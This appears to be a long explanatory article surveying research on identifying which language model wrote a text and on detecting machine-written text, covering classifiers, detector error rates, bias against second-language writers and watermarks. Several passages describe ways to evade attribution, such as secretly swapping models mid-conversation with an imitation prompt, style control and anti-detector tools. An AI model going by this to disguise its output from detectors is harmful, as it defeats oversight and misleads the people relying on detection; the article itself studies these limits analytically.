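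This kind of training passes on stylistic habits, including ones nobody has noticed, just as training on a novelist's work does. OpenAI suspects this happened with the goblins when it trained on its models' own outputs.

It is harder to show that a company's model acquired its style this way. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, the blogger cmart (2026) says Kimi K3 uses short, punchy sentences like Claude's and attributes them to training on Claude's outputs, but offers no measurements. The similarity might also come from shared web data, which now includes a lot of text by Claude, or from companies rewarding the same kind of answer.

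SourcePulse's *slop-forensics by sam-paech* explains that Paech's tool, slop-forensics, treats models as species and their overused words as genetic traits, then uses software from biology to draw a family tree. Models close together on the tree share measurable habits, which is better evidence of similarity than a reader's impression. Closeness doesn't prove descent, because almost all the models share words such as "flickered". A tree also has no good place for a model like Opusfied, which has Gemma's weights but learned its prose from Claude.

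FTPO avoids introducing a second model's habits because its alternatives come from the model's own list of plausible tokens. Developers who add general instruction data to preserve a model's abilities, as ConicCat did, risk bringing back some of the default style if another chatbot wrote the answers.

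## Telling which model wrote a text

A model's measurable writing habits together form its style fingerprint, which distinguishes its writing from that of people and other models. Attribution uses this fingerprint to decide which of several known models wrote a text. It could help an investigator find out which model a scammer uses, or help a customer check that a company is running the model it advertises. Attribution can also test style control, because a model should be hard to identify if an instruction has fully replaced its style.

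### Choosing from a short list

To build an attribution classifier, researchers usually send the same prompts to every candidate model, label each answer with its source and train the classifier on the labelled answers. For a new text, the classifier estimates a probability for each candidate and picks the highest:

guess = the model m with the largest P(m | text)

Telling which of several candidate models wrote a text is easier than telling whether a human or a machine wrote it. Researchers can generate as many labelled examples as they need from each candidate, on the same subjects, and each candidate is a single source with a fairly consistent style. A detector of machine-written text has to separate millions of human writers from every model in use, including models its developers have never seen.

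The short list of candidates also makes the results look better than they are, because the classifier has to pick one even if none of them wrote the text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier without any of Grok's answers and then tested it on some. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT.

### Where the fingerprint lies

For their main test, Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 answers from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model, and it identified the source of the rest 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

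The researchers then applied one alteration at a time to all the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered set. The results therefore show how much identifying information remains after each alteration, but not whether a classifier trained on unaltered answers could tell which model wrote an altered text.

| Version of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
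| The same, with the words shuffled | 88.9% |
| The same, with the letters shuffled | 39.1% |
| Only the formatting kept | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

The classifier can identify most answers from vocabulary alone, even after shuffling the words has destroyed the grammar and the argument. GPT-4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Even very common words helped, since Claude used "the", "and" and "of" less than the other models did. Letter frequencies were almost the same in all five models, but the classifier still did better than chance on shuffled letters, perhaps because the shuffled texts kept their length.

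For the formatting test, the researchers replaced every word with "xxx", leaving only features such as headings, bold type and bullet points. Models' distinctive formatting probably comes largely from post-training. In a comparison of four small open-weight models, formatting alone identified which model wrote a text 77.7% of the time for the assistant versions but only 38.5% for the base versions, compared with 25% for guessing. The two kinds of model had different prompts, which may explain some of the gap.

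Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that meaning matters more than exact wording. But a close paraphrase also keeps the order of the points, the amount of detail and probably some of the layout, so the classifier may be using structure as much as meaning. A one-paragraph summary removes most of that structure, and accuracy falls much further.

The shuffled texts keep the words but lose their order, while the paraphrases change the words but roughly keep the structure. Either is still enough to identify the model with about 90% accuracy. Vocabulary and structural habits can therefore each identify a model, so removing its favourite phrases, or banning headings and bullet points, leaves other clues in place.

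### Eight model families and four kinds of evidence

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, separated these kinds of evidence more systematically. They collected answers to 799 prompts from 19 models in eight families. The main test used eight models, one from each family, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. These included GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

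They measured four groups of features. The "stripped" texts in the table have no formatting, punctuation or capital letters, and are missing some words at the beginning and end.

| Features | Original | Stripped | Paraphrased | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, layout, punctuation and repetition | 52.4% | 25.6% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Grammar and vocabulary statistics | 60.7% | 49.6% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
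| Particular words and letter sequences | 80.1% | 67.8% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| Embedding, mainly of meaning | 66.0% | 50.9% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| All four | 81.4% | 67.0% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

Particular words and letter sequences were the best single kind of evidence throughout. Combining all four kinds of evidence added little for the original texts, which fits the idea that the four kinds contain much of the same information.

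Modarres and colleagues reported 81.4%, compared with 97.1% in Sun's earlier study, but they had more candidates to choose from, only about 640 training answers per model, and a much simpler classifier. A similarly simple classifier in Sun's study, based on words and word pairs, reached 85.5%. The difference between the two studies' results therefore doesn't show that models have become more alike.

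The classifier's accuracy depended heavily on the task. When Modarres and colleagues trained it on their other prompts, it identified the model behind 95.3% of arguments and advice and 87.8% of creative texts, but only 35.9% of rewritten passages. A model that rewrites somebody else's text has fewer choices to make, so fewer of its own habits appear. Identifying a chatbot that edited a person's draft is therefore probably much harder than identifying one that wrote the whole text.

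Models from the same family can also be hard to tell apart. The classifier distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B with only 61.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, but it distinguished two versions of Mistral Small with 94.4% accuracy.

### The same models in Persian and Chinese

Modarres and colleagues also translated the prompts and had the same eight models answer in Persian and Mandarin Chinese. A classifier trained and tested on the Persian answers scored 86.4%, and one trained and tested on the Chinese answers scored 83.6%, both close to the English result.

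Classifiers trained on text in one language were much less accurate on text in another. For these tests, the researchers left out features based on particular words and letter sequences, which rarely carry over between scripts. With the other features combined, accuracy ranged from 19.7% (trained on Persian, tested on English) to 39.0% (trained on English, tested on Chinese). The grammar features came from software for English, so their poor results are weak evidence about whether grammatical habits carry over.

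A further test suggests that more of the fingerprint is common to the three languages than those figures imply. An embedding mostly reflects the subject of a text, which all the answers to a prompt share. The researchers therefore took the embedding e_m of each model's answer and subtracted the average over the eight models' answers to the same prompt:

e′_m = e_m − (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_8) / 8

The remainder is how one model's answer differs from the others'. Using these differences raised accuracy between languages to 45–59%. The method can't identify a single text found online, because it requires answers from all the candidate models to the same prompt.

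Sun's classifier did far better on answers translated into Chinese, but it had been trained on translated answers. A model evidently has a recognisable style in each language, and a classifier has to learn most of that style separately for each one.

### When the circumstances change

A classifier can also learn features of how researchers collected the texts. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested newer systems, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on questions about gifts, companies and products. In 97.8% of cases, a classifier correctly identified which of five systems had written the answer, and 24 measurements of layout alone gave 95.8% accuracy. But the classifier attributed none of 120 Grok answers to Grok when they came from a separate collection made with web search switched on. The Grok version may have differed too, so web search isn't necessarily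 the cause.

### Taking over another model's conversation

*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) examines a change of context that involves no style instruction. Some resellers of access to AI models could save money by starting a conversation with an expensive model and then quietly switching to a cheaper one. The cheaper model receives the whole conversation as context, including the expensive model's replies.

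In the experiments, one model wrote the first four replies and another took over from the fifth, while the user's messages stayed the same. A classifier trained on ordinary conversations scored the fifth reply by the log-odds that the earlier model had written it. Tian compared this score with that of the new model's fifth reply in a conversation it had written from the start. Over ten pairs of models, the takeover raised the score by 6.5 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 670. Even after such a large shift, the classifier could still attribute the reply to another model, since odds of 1 to 10,000 would become about 1 to 15.

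For some pairs of models, the shift made the switch harder to detect. The classifier used a cut-off meant to flag only 5% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's own replies as another model's. It flagged 87% of Claude Haiku 5.5's replies when Haiku had written the whole conversation, but only 54% when Haiku took over from Sonnet. When DeepSeek took over from Sonnet, the rate fell from 97% to 72%. The classifier still flagged 96% of replies from open-weight models.

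Tian had other models restate the earlier replies, which removed 2.7 of the 6.5 points of drift when GPT-6 Luna restated them and 4.3 when a small Qwen model did. The content stayed roughly the same, so much of the drift must come from the style of the earlier replies. In a further test, a third model rewrote the earlier replies in its own style, and the new model's reply became more like the third model's. Direct copying explains little of the drift, since only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's replies appeared earlier in the conversation, and hiding those sequences from the classifier left the shift unchanged.

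The drift lasts, but it is less clear how strong it remains. Tian's main test found a shift of 6.2 points six turns after the new model took over, almost as large as at the start. According to a separate description of the results, the drift weakens within one or two turns but remains above zero up to the twelfth turn of the conversation. For open-weight models, most of the lasting drift disappeared when Tian replaced the first model's replies with the new model's own restatements, so it depends mainly on the old replies still being in the context. When the user moved on to an unrelated task, the shift was only about 1.5 points.

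When taking over from an open-weight model, Sonnet drifted 4.0 points towards it and GPT-6.1 Sol drifted 0.2, while open-weight models drifted 6.8 to 12.9 points.

Earlier replies in a conversation affect a model's style much like writing samples do, even though nobody chose them for that purpose. A user who switches models mid-conversation may therefore not get the new model's default style, but can start a new chat to see it.

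### What style instructions leave in place

A model can remain identifiable even when its system prompt asks for a particular style. For *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) wrote system prompts for 20 kinds of assistant, including concise, formal, cheerful, playful and Socratic ones, and made 20 more by shortening or rewording some of them. Six models, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.1 8B, then held conversations on 70 everyday topics. A classifier identified the model from a few turns 98% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

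The system prompts left their own traces in the text without erasing the model's. When a classifier had to choose between two of the 20 main prompts, it identified the one GPT-4.1 nano had received 97% of the time on average, but only 78% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B. When it had to choose among all 20, its accuracy was at best 63%, for GPT-4o mini, and only about 20% for Llama, compared with 5% for guessing.

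The 98% applies to familiar prompts, because the classifier had trained on other conversations that used the same prompts. White and colleagues tested unfamiliar prompts in a different task, where software had to decide whether two conversations came from the same combination of model and prompt. It scored a matching pair above a non-matching one about 77% of the time. But both conversations in a pair always came from the same model, so this result doesn't show whether an unfamiliar prompt would hide which model wrote a text.

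The prompts were also mild. Each described some kind of helpful assistant in a few sentences. None included lists of phrases to avoid, writing samples or instructions to imitate another model's style.

Narrower instructions had little effect on identification in Sun's study. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the researchers told four small open-weight models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text without lists or bold type.

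Tian's study tested a more deliberate disguise on open-weight models, using a system prompt that told the new model to imitate the one it had replaced. To detect the switch, Tian sent the same conversation to the original model four times and checked whether the suspect reply looked less like that model's writing than its own four replies did. A genuine reply would come last of the five by chance one time in five, so the test combines the results of several turns. After four turns, it caught 90% of switches made without a disguise. This rate fell to 78% when the new model wrote eight replies and sent the one most like the original model's. The imitation prompt reduced the rate by less.

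None of these experiments tests whether a model can be identified after stronger style control, such as editing its text with a skill file like Humanizer, imitating a particular person from samples or fine-tuning on a novelist's books. Fine-tuning seems the most likely of these to hide which model wrote a text, since a model can also pick up another's fingerprint by training on its outputs. To test prompts, researchers would still need to train a classifier only on each model's default style and then give it texts written under long, unfamiliar style instructions.

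## Telling whether a machine wrote a text

A classifier that identifies which model wrote a text chooses from a short list of models. Teachers, editors and competition judges usually have no such list and mostly want to know whether a person wrote the text. Many of the methods they can use depend on style, so changing a model's style should make those methods less reliable. The size of the effect depends on which features the reader or detector uses.

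### Readers who write with chatbots

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to judge whether non-fiction articles were written by a human or a machine, in batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote the other half from the same headlines. In the first batch, the four readers who did not use chatbots for writing identified 57% of the machine articles but also mislabelled about half of the human ones, which is little better than guessing. The five who often wrote or edited with chatbots identified 93% of the machine articles on average and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones.

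Only these five went on to judge all 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong once, when most of them mistook a machine-written article for a human-written one. They had no training for the task, and nobody told them which answers were right.

The vote accounts for much of this accuracy. Suppose that each of five readers misses 10% of machine articles and that their mistakes are unrelated. The vote fails only if at least three of them miss the same article, which has a probability of

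10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

The five readers looked for different things. One noticed that machine articles kept quoting people called Emily or Sarah, while another checked whether quotations sounded like speech. Individually, they identified between 59% and 97% of the machine articles and mistook between 1% and 12% of the human ones for machine writing. An editor who asks one experienced colleague gets accuracy somewhere in those ranges.

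The readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, and grammar or punctuation in 25%. Originality and the sound of quotations each came up in slightly under a quarter. A user can change many of these cues with an instruction or a skill file.

For the last batch, the researchers tried to make articles by OpenAI's o1-pro seem human. The table shows how many of these the readers and three detectors caught, compared with ordinary o1-pro articles. Binoculars is an open detector that measures how predictable a text is.

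| | Ordinary articles | Articles meant to seem human |
|---|---|---|
| Five readers, by vote | 97% | 100% |
| Pangram | 100% | 90% |
| GPTZero | 77% | 47% |
| Binoculars | 73% | 7% |

Each percentage is based on 30 articles, so small differences mean little. The measure of predictability failed almost completely. The readers relied less on vocabulary, which appeared in 42% of their correct explanations, down from 57%, and more on other cues. They noticed, for example, that the articles gave too many people titles such as "Dr.". They were also less confident. One of the five readers had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and identified none of the 30 articles as machine-written.

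The models in this study date from 2024, and the human articles were all professional journalism. The vote misclassified none of the 150 human articles as machine-written, but the true error rate for human articles could still be up to about 2%. Five readers at $2 each cost $10 per article, which is affordable for a disputed prize but not for every submission to a journal.

### Why classifiers fail on new styles

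Developers train a classifier on labelled human and machine texts. It gives each text a score s between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a machine text and 0 for a human one, the error is

loss = −[y ln s + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)]

and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The developers then score a separate set of human texts and choose a threshold that only a small share of them exceed, often 1%. The detector flags any text that scores above the threshold.

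This training rewards any feature that separates the two sets of texts. If all the machine texts overuse the same fifty words, a classifier can separate the sets almost perfectly by relying on those words, so training does little to teach it other features. It will then miss a machine text that doesn't contain those words.

Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, measured this effect by training a separate classifier for each combination of seven models, six ways of prompting and four kinds of text. The classifiers were nearly perfect on new texts of the kind they were trained on. Accuracy fell to 80–89% when either the training texts or the test texts came from prompts that contained three human-written examples. The other kinds of prompt, including one that asked for the style of a single human text, made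 relatively little difference.

Changing the subject reduced accuracy more. Classifiers trained on scientific abstracts were right about news articles as little as 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Xia and colleagues tested whether any of 80 linguistic features explained the drop. The passive voice, which is common in abstracts, seemed to matter, but no feature remained significant once they corrected for testing so many. They used small open classifiers trained on a few thousand texts each, whereas commercial detectors train on far more varied material.

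A new model, like a new prompt, can make machine-written text harder to detect. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. They set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. A classifier trained on a model's own rewrites typically caught 99.9% of those rewrites. Classifiers trained only on rewrites by the same company's earlier models still caught more than 85% for 18 of the 20 models tested, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

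Vocabulary explains much of this pattern. The researchers compared the word frequencies P and Q of two models' rewrites using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w) / M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w) / M(w)]

M is the average of P and Q, and the sums run over all words w. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models have no words in common. The further apart two models were, the worse a classifier trained on one did on the other (rank correlation −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their predecessors. Fine-tuning and long lists of banned words also change a model's word frequencies, so they probably cause similar failures, but Nakajima and Mizuno did not test that.

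Detectors still make errors when their training covers every model. Running 23 classifiers side by side, one for each model, caught nearly all the rewrites but flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts as machine-written, because each classifier added its own false alarms. A single classifier trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

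### How the leading detectors perform

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, covering 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the texts that a machine had written entirely. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general model, also caught 97% when the researchers asked it for a verdict without examples or web access. One author works at Pangram.

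The general models also output reasons for their verdicts, which most detectors don't, but a plausible reason can be wrong. Explanations from Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date in the text earlier than the first chatbots as proof that the text was human. The model's accuracy on human texts that a model had rewritten was about 80% overall, but 35% when it gave this reason.

Nakajima and Mizuno's results for an earlier version of Pangram, 3.3.2, look much worse. That version missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, even though the researchers counted a text as missed only if Pangram called it fully human. The two studies hardly conflict, because Desai and colleagues' figure is for texts that a machine had composed, while Nakajima and Mizuno used short abstracts whose content came from people. Pangram also retired version 3.3.2 at the end of September.

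Detector makers dispute some independent tests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago study of 1,992 passages, found that Pangram almost never mistook human writing for machine writing, or the reverse, on medium-length and long texts. GPTZero says the researchers read the wrong field in the data its software returned. When GPTZero reran the test, it scored 99.5% and Pangram scored 99.1%. This is weaker evidence than the original study because GPTZero was testing its own product. GPTZero also complains that academic papers treat detectors as if they never changed, and often leave out the version number. That complaint is fair, since Nakajima and Mizuno's figures already describe a product that nobody can use any more.

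The most accurate detectors seem to depend most on the default style. Anand and colleagues found that the detectors best at telling assistants' text from people's also showed the largest gap between assistants and base models. This fits the sharp drop in Pangram's detection rate after fine-tuning on a novelist's works.

### Human texts that detectors flag

If a detector flags a text written before chatbots existed as machine-written, researchers can be sure the flag is wrong. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts from 2013 to 2015. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used archived web pages from a control period, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used a small sample of human texts from a public benchmark.

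| Test | Detector | Human texts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pangram 4 | 20,100 | 2 |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 9,687 | 0 |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 9,687 | 1 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 3.3.2 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero | 306 | 0 each |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram and GPTZero | 200 | 0 each |

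If a detector flags none of n human-written texts, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 1.5% for the smallest of these tests. The larger tests are strong evidence that Pangram rarely flags older human prose.

A detector's false positive rate can depend on which labels count as a flag, because Pangram and GPTZero also label some texts as "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found a much higher false positive rate in admissions essays from before ChatGPT when "mixed" counted as a flag. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when low-confidence verdicts also counted.

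Nobody knows which recent texts a machine wrote. Karr and colleagues found that the detector Pangram flagged 14.9% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Pangram's rate was 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Theologians may use chatbots more than chemists do, or their prose may look more like a chatbot's, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

Detectors are also weak on short passages. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist deBoer (2026) reports that Pangram labelled about 300 words of one of his essays entirely machine-written, but labelled the whole essay of about 5,000 words entirely human, both with high confidence. He says he wrote all of it himself.

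### People writing in a second language

Early detectors made far more mistakes with some groups of writers than with others. In a test described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), seven detectors flagged more than half of a set of English essays by foreign learners as machine-written, but almost none by American eighth-graders. The learners' essays that all seven flagged had especially low perplexity. A writer with a limited vocabulary tends to choose common words, which a detector based on predictability can mistake for a machine's.

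The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detector company Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers of English only in texts under 300 words. The same paper mentions anecdotal reports of people and detectors mistaking autistic writing for machine text.

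Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers, before and after professional editing. For manuscripts from before 2023, the false positive rate ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on how highly a model ranks each word. A detector that flags everything probably has a threshold that doesn't suit this kind of text.

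The edits are better evidence about style because the author and content stayed the same. They raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17% to 8%. One co-author works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. Park and colleagues tested no commercial detectors, so these rates are weak evidence of how Pangram or GPTZero would perform.

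### Texts that a person and a model both worked on

People often have a model improve something they wrote. Karr and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash rewrite abstracts to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% of the older ones and 49% of the recent ones. The researchers present this as a stand-in for permitted editing, but the model was free to rewrite whole sentences. The detectors might flag fewer abstracts if the model corrected only the grammar.

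Whether such a flag is an error depends on what counts as machine-written. One of the collections Desai and colleagues used counts a human text as machine prose even when a model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. A university might allow students to polish an essay with a model but not to generate one, and detectors are poor at telling polished essays from generated ones. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the consequence for journals.

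Tools made to defeat detectors can work very well, so a detector may miss someone who set out to deceive while flagging an honest author who had help with the wording.

### Signs of a machine in the plot

The *StoryScope* classifier uses features of a story's narrative and none of its style. When Russell and colleagues had Gemini edit 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, overwritten passages and similar faults, the classifier's score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9 out of 100. The drop was small partly because a change of style affects a story's sentences much more than its events.

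The features describe what the writer chose to include. The narrator explained the theme in 77% of the machine stories and 52% of the human ones. Bodily sensations conveyed emotion in 81% of the machine stories and 38% of the human ones, and 79% of the machine stories had no subplots, compared with 57% of the human ones. Human authors referred to specific books or writers about twice as often as the machines did.

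On unedited stories, a classifier that read the raw text did even better, scoring 99.9. The researchers tested only the narrative classifier on the edited stories, so the study doesn't show how much the raw-text classifier's score would have dropped. Gemini 3 Flash also read the full text when it recorded the narrative features, so style may have influenced some of its answers. The human stories came from published anthologies. A beginner might write a tidy plot with a stated moral, and the study doesn't measure how often the narrative classifier would mistake such a story for a machine's.

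Desai and colleagues tested a more thorough change of style, using stories in which people had retold a model's ideas in their own words. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as a machine's in 98% of these stories, Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. The sample probably included only about 50 such stories, but the results suggest that some evidence of a machine's planning can remain when a person writes every sentence. That evidence will be much weaker if the user supplies the plot, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did for their fine-tuned models.

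### What a flag and a clean result are worth

Suppose a machine wrote a fifth of the texts a publisher receives, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts. A fifth is plausible in some markets, since *StoryScope* cites a sample of 14,000 self-published novels in which Pangram flagged nearly 20%. The table shows the detector's results for 1,000 texts, first when the machine texts are in the default style and it catches 97% of them, and then when style control cuts the catch rate to 30%.

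| | Catches 97% | Catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts flagged | 194 | 60 |
| Human texts flagged | 8 | 8 |
| **Share of flags that are right** | **96%** | **88%** |
| Machine texts not flagged | 6 | 140 |
| Human texts not flagged | 792 | 792 |
| **Share of unflagged texts that are machine-written** | **0.75%** | **15%** |

The publisher can still mostly trust a flag, but a clean result is now almost useless, because it only lowers the probability that a text is machine-written from 20% to 15%.

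If t is the catch rate and f the false positive rate, a flag multiplies the odds that a machine wrote the text by t / f, and a clean result multiplies them by (1 − t) / (1 − f). Style control cuts the multiplier for a flag from 97 to 30, which still raises the odds a lot. It also moves the multiplier for a clean result from 0.03 to 0.71, so a clean result now changes the odds little.

A stricter threshold doesn't help show that a text is human-written. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01% of human texts and still caught 30% of machine ones, 99.9% of its flags would be right, but 15% of the unflagged texts would be machine-written.

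A lower catch rate reduces the share of correct flags more when machine texts are rare. If a machine wrote 2% of the submissions and the false positive rate is 1%, 66% of flags are correct at the higher catch rate and 38% at the lower one.

### Whether to act on a flag

In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with a story that the AI detector Pangram flagged as almost entirely machine-written. Kundizeza says the story is "entirely my work". According to The Week's *Pangram* (2026), the company claims its detector is wrong in one of 24,000 cases.

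If that false positive rate holds for the kind of text in dispute, a flag is strong evidence that a machine wrote the text, even when style control has reduced the share of machine texts the detector catches. But at that rate, publishers checking a million human texts would still wrongly flag about 40 of them. It is also hard to confirm that the rate holds, because a company can measure it only on texts whose authors it already knows.

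In *Pangram is not an oracle*, published in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Emily (2026) objects that "accuracy" combines two kinds of error, missing machine text and flagging human text, that harm different people. Pangram reports only the first for some tests and only the second for others. In one test, it produced no false positives on 25,996 student essays, including those by English learners. Emily writes that perfect results usually mean something is wrong with a test, such as test texts having got into the training data. She also places the Caine dispute in a longer history of demands that Black authors prove their credibility.

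*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) accepts that detectors can perform very well on test collections, but disputes that a detector's score proves a text's origin regardless of context. A result of "80% AI" is the software's output, not independent confirmation that a machine wrote 80% of the text.

No single feature appears only in human writing or only in machine writing, as Wikipedia's volunteers say of their own list, but several features together give stronger evidence than one. By *StoryScope*'s figures, a narrator who explains the theme raises the odds of a machine author by a factor of 77 / 52, or about 1.5, and emotion shown through the body raises them by a factor of about 2.1. If the two features were independent, a story with both would have about 3.2 times the original odds. A classifier can combine hundreds of features, so the lack of a decisive one doesn't make detection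 impossible. But it does mean that people whose habits happen to match a chatbot's can't point to any single feature to prove that they wrote the text themselves.

Institutions differ in how they use a flag. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, the AI conference NeurIPS ran Pangram on every submission to its 2026 position paper track and rejected 178 (18.4%) without review. The journal *PNAS Nexus* lists Pangram among several tools for assessing submissions. Karr and colleagues argue that a flag should only start an inquiry, in which the institution also looks at drafts and asks the author to explain the work. This takes more time, but it gives a wrongly flagged author a chance to answer.

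Asking writers whether they used a machine is useful only if the answer can change the decision. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the ghostwriter Sally McGraw says a prospective client told her in writing that several detectors had flagged her sample. She told the client she had written it herself but did not press the matter, and she has since changed the way she writes. The Week also quotes a *Slate* writer, Alex Kirshner, who runs his drafts through Pangram before publication and rewrites his own sentences to satisfy it. Human writers are now changing their style because of detectors, and future detectors will have to tell their altered prose from machine text too.

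### Watermarks and records of how a text was made

A watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds to a text while the model writes. In a well-known scheme, a secret key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into two halves at every step. The software slightly raises the scores of the tokens in one half, called green, before it draws the next token. Anyone with the key can later count the green tokens. If G of a text's N tokens are green, the test statistic is

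z = (G − N/2) / √(N/4)

An unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones. If a text of that length has 140, z is about 5.7, a score that fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts would reach.

The watermark comes from how the software draws tokens, so it doesn't depend on a particular style. A model imitating a novelist or avoiding em dashes still favours green tokens wherever several tokens would fit. The watermark is weaker in short or formulaic texts, where the model has few choices, and it fades as editing replaces the marked words.

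Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer point out that detectors can examine any text, whereas watermarking requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model controls how the software draws tokens and can leave the watermark out. Emily writes that the world would be different if society had insisted on watermarks, with large penalties for systems that lack them. Such a law could bind companies, but it would be hard to enforce against people who run a downloaded model at home. The absence of a watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote a text.

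Records of the writing process don't depend on style either. Karr and colleagues list drafts, revision histories and disclosures of AI use. A file that shows an essay growing over two weeks, with abandoned paragraphs and corrected mistakes, is good but not conclusive evidence of human work, since a person can type out a model's text by hand. Many honest writers keep no drafts, so missing drafts don't prove that a machine wrote the text. A company that runs a model could also compare a disputed text with its users' past conversations, if it keeps them and privacy rules allow it. It would have no record of text from an open-weight model run on someone's own computer.
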